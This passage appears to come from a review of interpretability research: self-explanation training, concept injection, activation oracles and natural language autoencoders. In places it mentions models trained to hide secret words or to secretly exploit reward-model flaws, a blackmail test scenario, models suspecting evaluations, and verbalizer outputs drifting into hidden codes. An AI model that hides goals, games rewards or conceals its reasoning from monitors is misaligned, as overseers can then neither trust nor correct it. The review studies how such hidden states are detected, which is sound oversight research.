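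A model that merely imitated its labels should have favoured the old behaviour, but the new behaviour may just have been easier to explain. To test this, Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen on the trained model's behaviour and explanations. On exam questions, the copy explained the trained model correctly 78.5% of the time, about ten percentage points less often than the trained model explained itself. Because the copy started as the same model, this gap is harder to attribute to unfamiliar activations than the gap between Qwen and Llama.

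The researchers also tested whether answering and explaining were linked inside the model. They swapped activations between prompts with the same cue but different effects, and measured how far each swap moved the answer and the explanation. The changes in the answer and explanation had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.527 in a model trained without the regulariser and 0.20 in the original model. This suggests that training led the model to use some of the same activations for both tasks. The evidence is less clear for the answer the model would give without the cue, because the correlation appeared when they swapped activations in one direction but not the other.

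The effect disappears under several conditions:

- Without the regulariser, the model's explanations fitted the original behaviour better than its current behaviour. A value of λ as low as 0.005 was enough to bring the effect back.
- When the researchers kept replacing the labels during training so that a fixed share matched the model's current behaviour, the effect appeared at 70% agreement but not at 60%.
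- It was also absent at the lowest learning rate, which makes each training step smallest, and when they trained only a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model.

Guo and colleagues think the labels must stay close enough to what the model currently does, but they also report that at high learning rates the model drifted far from its labels and the effect became stronger. The effect also occurred when all the labels came from Llama, whose labels matched Qwen's only 53% of the time, although the share of correct explanations fell from 88% to 69%. Nobody can yet fully explain when the effect occurs.

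A model trained to explain itself can also explain behaviour the labels never covered. The researchers made up exam questions about imaginary science and trained the model to give particular answers, without training it to explain them. For 90.5% of these questions and 79.8% of new ones of the same kind, the model then correctly predicted how removing a cue would affect its answer. Developers could therefore combine explanation training with other post-training without constantly replacing the labels.

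These results are strong evidence against simple imitation, since no label described the new behaviour. They are weaker evidence that the model knows its reasons, because it could work out its answer with and without the cue and report whether the two answers differ. That report would be faithful and useful to an overseer, but it would cover only a cue already mentioned in the question. Guo and colleagues do not claim that the model is aware of its own states.

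### Planting a concept in the activations

A model might also seem to report on its activations when it is only responding to the text that produced them. In one kind of experiment, researchers labelled sentences according to the activations the sentences produced in a model, showed the model some of the labelled sentences, and asked it to label new ones. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) showed that simple classifiers given only the sentences did as well as the model or better. The sentences described good and bad actions, such as telling a crying baby "I love you" or "I hate you", so a model could often guess the labels from what the sentences meant. With arbitrary labels, the model did little better than it would have by always picking the more common label.

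In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic avoided this problem by planting concepts directly in Claude's activations. For example, he added the pattern for text in capital letters while Claude was processing an ordinary prompt, told it that he might have inserted a thought, and asked whether it noticed one. The prompt did not reveal the concept. Claude sometimes reported a thought about loudness or shouting. The best-performing model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the planted concept only about 20% of the time.

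Even a low success rate is interesting here, because an outsider who read only the prompt could not have named the concept, and imitating human descriptions of thoughts would not tell Claude which concept to report. But Singh and colleagues point out that Lindsey compared only normal and altered activations, so "someone changed my activations" and "something about my state is unusual" were true in exactly the same trials. They added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept and nobody changed its activations. Four open-weight models often reported that someone had changed their activations in these trials too, even though the instructions explained the difference. Singh and colleagues could not run the test on the Claude models that Lindsey used, so those might do better.

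Lederman and Mahowald argue that models can detect that something is wrong without being able to identify the planted concept. An explanation requires identification, because a user who asks why a model rejected a loan application wants to know which consideration mattered.

Singh and colleagues argue that even perfect detection would not prove that a model introspects, in the sense of representing its own states as its own. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever activation values became unusually large. Its reports would be true, and an outsider who saw only the text could not match them, but the rule would only be checking whether a number had passed a threshold. To tell such a rule from real self-monitoring, researchers would have to examine how the model produces its reports as well as how often they are right.

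## Translating a model's internal activity into text

Researchers can avoid relying on a model's reports about itself by training a second model to describe its activations in words. This second model is hard to train because nobody can write out the correct description of an activation. Researchers train activation oracles to answer questions about activations, using questions with known answers. Natural language autoencoders can be trained without known answers. One model describes an activation, another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and training rewards them when the rebuilt activation closely matches the original.

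### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as part of its input and answers questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, ran a target model on a text, collected some of its activations and inserted them into prompts such as "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" Each question mark before the question holds a place for one activation. If h is the oracle's own activation at that place and v is the one from the target model, the oracle continues with

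h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. The formula keeps the direction of v but gives it the same length as h, so activations from different layers arrive at a similar strength.

The oracle trained on about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about the target model's instructions, such as what tone it was supposed to adopt. Others were yes-or-no questions about the text, such as whether a film review was positive. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the ones whose activations it received. Any document can supply examples of this last kind.

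In a harder test, oracles had to report information that was not in the text. The test used 20 copies of Google's Gemma 2 9B, each trained to help a user guess a secret word without saying it. An oracle trained only on activations from the original Gemma named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, models had learned invented facts about fictional people, and oracles received only the activations from "My name is" and a person's name. Oracles for open-weight models named facts such as the person's favourite food about 14% of the time, up from 5% without training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 did so 35% of the time.

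On many other questions, a correct answer doesn't show that the oracle has read the model's state. It may have reconstructed the text from the activations and then answered from the text, as any reader could. Researchers call this text inversion. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that on common tests of an earlier activation reader, a model given only the text could do just as well.

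Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use*, designed a test that text inversion could not pass. They gave a model maths problems that were either complete or missing a necessary number, and looked for neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that appeared in its reasoning about both. The wording was therefore the same whether or not a number was missing. In 53 of 54 cases, the oracle gave the same verdict on whether information was missing.

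Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, replied that some poor results of this kind come from how researchers score the answers. Some oracles answer "no" to almost every question, but assign "no" a lower probability when the right answer is "yes". On one test of whether a model was flattering the user, an oracle's answers were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing, yet its probabilities ranked a flattering case above an honest one 83% of the time. This bias doesn't explain the result with the maths problems, however, where the oracle reported missing information in 59% of the complete problems.

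Oracles also give confident answers that are only guesses. Asking the same question several times helps identify the more reliable answers. On a secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues found that single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When they kept only answers given in at least eight of ten attempts, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of cases had such an answer.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

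An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, described one in which the compressed form is English text. It uses three copies of the same language model:

- The target model stays fixed and supplies an activation, h.
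- The verbalizer receives h in place of one word of its prompt and writes a description, z, made up of four or five short passages.
- The reconstructor is a copy cut off at the layer that h came from. It reads z and produces a guess at the original activation, ĥ.

The measure of success is the squared distance between h and ĥ, which one gets by subtracting the two lists of numbers entry by entry, squaring the differences and adding them up. It serves as the loss for one model and, with a minus sign, as the reward for the other:

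reconstructor's loss = ‖h − ĥ‖²

verbalizer's reward = −‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor can learn in the usual way, because one can calculate how a tiny change in each of its parameters would change ĥ. The verbalizer can't, because its parameters affect ĥ only through the words it chooses, and a word can't change by a tiny amount. It learns by reinforcement learning instead. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, the current reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from each, and training makes the descriptions that led to closer reconstructions more probable. Each training step updates both models.

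Researchers report the quality of the reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained:

fraction explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation, so the second term is the reconstructor's error divided by the error from always guessing the average, regardless of the description. If these errors are 0.15 and 0.5, the fraction explained is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7, compared with 1 for perfect reconstruction.

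A plain copy of the target model writes nonsense when used as a verbalizer, because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a warm start. They cut off ordinary texts at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be "thinking about" there, which in effect produced summaries of the text. The verbalizer learned to produce each summary from the matching activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. This alone brought the fraction explained to between 0.3 and 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

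Nothing in the loss or the reward requires the description to be readable or true. A secret code would score just as well if the reconstructor could decode it. In early runs without the warm start, some descriptions became garbled while the reconstruction kept improving. The warm start gives the verbalizer a readable style, and a KL penalty, like the one Guo and colleagues used to limit changes in behaviour, keeps it close to that style. The verbalizer could also score well by copying the input, but its descriptions are under 500 tokens, too short to hold many of the inputs.

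The researchers checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstruction became only slightly worse, so it seems to depend on what the words mean. These safeguards keep the text readable, but they don't ensure that it is true.

### Changing a rhyme and tracing a fault

The researchers tested the method on the couplet in which an earlier Claude model had chosen the rhyme "rabbit" before starting the second line. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the same first line, about someone grabbing a carrot, and had the verbalizer describe the activation at the line break. The description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. They then changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor and calculated

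Δ = ĥ(edited description) − ĥ(original description)

Adding a scaled version of Δ to Opus's activation at the line break changed the rhyme about half the time, producing lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Some of the other lines were incoherent.

This shows that the reconstructor can turn words into changes that the model acts on. It is weaker evidence that the original description was right, because Δ may simply have made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. Opus's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and when a user asked for a random odd number, Opus usually gave an even one without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and used the difference in the same way. Opus then gave odd numbers much more often, though the edit had not named any number. But the original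 behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it on the public version of Opus.

The most convincing case involved a fault that nobody had planted in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another foreign language. In one such conversation the user mentioned vodka, but the descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and Opus still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In five conversations, each with a different reply language, the descriptions mentioned that language long before Opus used it and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

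Opus seemed fixated on the idea that the user's real language was not English. The researchers suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. The descriptions had led them to a cause that they could confirm from the data alone.

In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result. Circuit tracing supported this, since features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while Opus was reading the problem.

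### False details and true themes

The descriptions in these cases also included invented details. For the couplet, the verbalizer quoted earlier lines that did not exist, including one about wearing a white jacket. To check how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split descriptions of Opus's activations into separate claims and compare each with the text Opus had been reading. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) reports that 64% of claims about a text's theme were correct, compared with 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. False claims were usually related to the text's subject. For a passage on the history of Korea's Joseon dynasty, for example, the verbalizer named a real chronicle of the period that the passage did not mention.

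Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) therefore advises reading for themes and confirming anything important by another method. Deleting a true claim also worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. The share of false claims stayed about the same during training, although one might expect the difference in reconstruction to make the verbalizer more truthful.

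Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, trained autoencoders for three smaller open-weight models and found that false claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved. They also examined four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open-weight models, and found that the text contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of the claims in their descriptions. Yet a judge model that saw only a description could pick the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. A description can evidently carry a lot of information about a text even when it gets most of the specifics wrong.

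Zhang and Turner showed that the reconstruction score depends very little on whether the explanations are true. They repeated the training on Qwen2.5-7B, but for one version they told Claude to make every statement in the warm-start summaries false. That version's final fraction explained was 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the normal version, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Even in the normal version, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning.

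One reason may be that the reconstruction depends mostly on a small part of each description. Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when it was supposed to lie, and an autoencoder that learned to write only the passage about the end of the text scored 0.67. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) replaced specific claims with false alternatives one at a time and found that the reconstruction detectably depended on only about 2% of them. This is a lower bound, because the test misses many claims that matter. But the score held up when Dingeto paraphrased the descriptions and fell sharply when Dingeto hid the content words, so a description's general meaning seems to matter much more than its details.

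Lek and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why the score can fail to reward true information. Suppose an activation has length 1 and is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions. But the reconstructor must make a single guess, also of length 1, and left and right are opposites, so its average squared error is 2 with or without the description. The verbalizer therefore gets no reward for a true and useful statement. When the researchers instead rewarded descriptions for narrowing down the possible activations, the descriptions remained informative and false claims increased less during training.

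### Whose knowledge the text contains

A verbalizer is a language model with knowledge and habits of its own, so it might guess a true description without reading it from the activation. Some evidence suggests that training removes habits that have nothing to do with the activation. Zhang and Turner added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every warm-start summary, and the verbalizer learned to end every description with it. The sentence disappeared within 100 steps of reinforcement learning because it took up space without helping the reconstructor.

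It is harder to rule out that the verbalizer's explanations draw on knowledge it shares with the target model. In one of Anthropic's tests, an automated investigator had to find the hidden motive of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The model's developers had trained it on documents about the flaws of reward models, the automatic scorers used in post-training, and taught it to exploit those flaws secretly. According to Anthropic, investigators that could use the autoencoder found the motive 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3% for those with other tools. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of the misbehaving model, so the information about the flaws could have come from its own parameters, and the activation may only have triggered its recall.

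Jakkli and colleagues observed something like this with an oracle for a Qwen model, which avoids some topics that are politically sensitive in China. The oracle could describe information the model left out, but on some topics it revealed more when it was given no activations. The oracle was itself a copy of Qwen, and its training had apparently made it less likely to avoid these topics.

Models trained to keep a secret word allow a fairer test, because a verbalizer made from the original model has never learned the secret. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), verbalizers named the word at 14% to 27% of positions, although a good guesser might also have worked it out from the model's hints. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) had a verbalizer describe the difference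 between a secret-keeping model's activations and the original model's. This should remove much of what comes from the text alone, and the verbalizer still recovered the word for most of the models. So the activations gave the verbalizer information it did not already have, at least when training had planted a single strong secret.

### How a translation differs from a self-explanation

A verbalizer receives one activation and nothing else from the conversation, and it learns without the ready-made feature descriptions that Li and colleagues used as training answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see two possible advantages over asking a model to explain itself. A model asked afterwards whether it suspected a test can reread the conversation and notice clues it had missed, whereas a verbalizer has little to draw new conclusions from. A model may also have reasons to present itself well,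 and a deceptive one might lie, while training rewards the verbalizer for conveying as much of the activation as it can.

This partly avoids the problem that Christiano and colleagues described, since reinforcement learning doesn't reward the verbalizer for telling people what they expect to hear. But it doesn't reward the truth either. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can identify an activation without explaining what the activation does. They imagine a description that links an activation to apologetic words, such as "unfortunately" or "sorry", and adds that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The link to apologetic words may be enough to rebuild the activation, so the claim about the model's choice, which is the actual explanation, could be false without lowering the score.

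Šekrst and Geld's argument matters most for states that nobody can check directly. Anthropic reports that verbalizers' descriptions suggested Opus 4.6 suspected a test on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Signs of suspicion tended to become rarer when the researchers rewrote test questions to look more realistic. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state distinguishes tests from real use, but point out that a state that only registered artificial-looking prompts would behave the same way.

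They propose testing such claims by editing them, as in the rhyme experiment. If changing "the model suspects a test" doesn't alter the reconstruction, the score doesn't support the claim. If the reconstruction does change, researchers can add that change to the model's activation and see whether the model behaves as the claim predicts. This test is a sensible minimum, but several explanations may predict the same behaviour. For instance, Opus's switch to odd numbers could reflect a changed belief about the reward or a changed memory of its instructions.

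### What one activation leaves out

Each description covers one layer at one position, and its content depends on which layer and position the researchers chose. In the hidden-motive test, verbalizers mentioned the flaws of reward models when they read a layer just before the middle of the network, but not when they read a layer two-thirds of the way through. In a test that gave Claude the chance to blackmail an engineer, Claude sometimes wrote that the scenario might be a test, but descriptions of the tokens right next to that remark mentioned no suspicion.

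A chain of reasoning also includes the links between steps, which a description of one activation doesn't cover. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, perfect descriptions of its rough estimate and its last digit would not have shown that it combined the two. Describing the activation at every token in order would give a list of states without showing which states led to later ones or affected the answer. Researchers still need to intervene on the model or trace its circuits to find that out.

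At about 500 tokens per description, describing every token in a 10,000-token chain of thought would take five million tokens, so in practice researchers examine selected passages. Reasoning may also be harder to translate than other text. *VERS* (2026) describes a small autoencoder for Qwen3-1.7B that explained only 0.304 of the variance on reasoning, much less than on web pages and chats.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) extended the method to read several layers and positions together and to handle long transcripts better. Their version made fewer false claims and did better on tests that included identifying whether a cue had misled a model. Longer training helped at first but eventually made some of these results worse. For ordinary reasoning models, reading the chain of thought is simpler, and Bauer and colleagues found that it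 often gives the same insight as an oracle. They expect oracles to be most useful for models that do much of their reasoning without writing it down.
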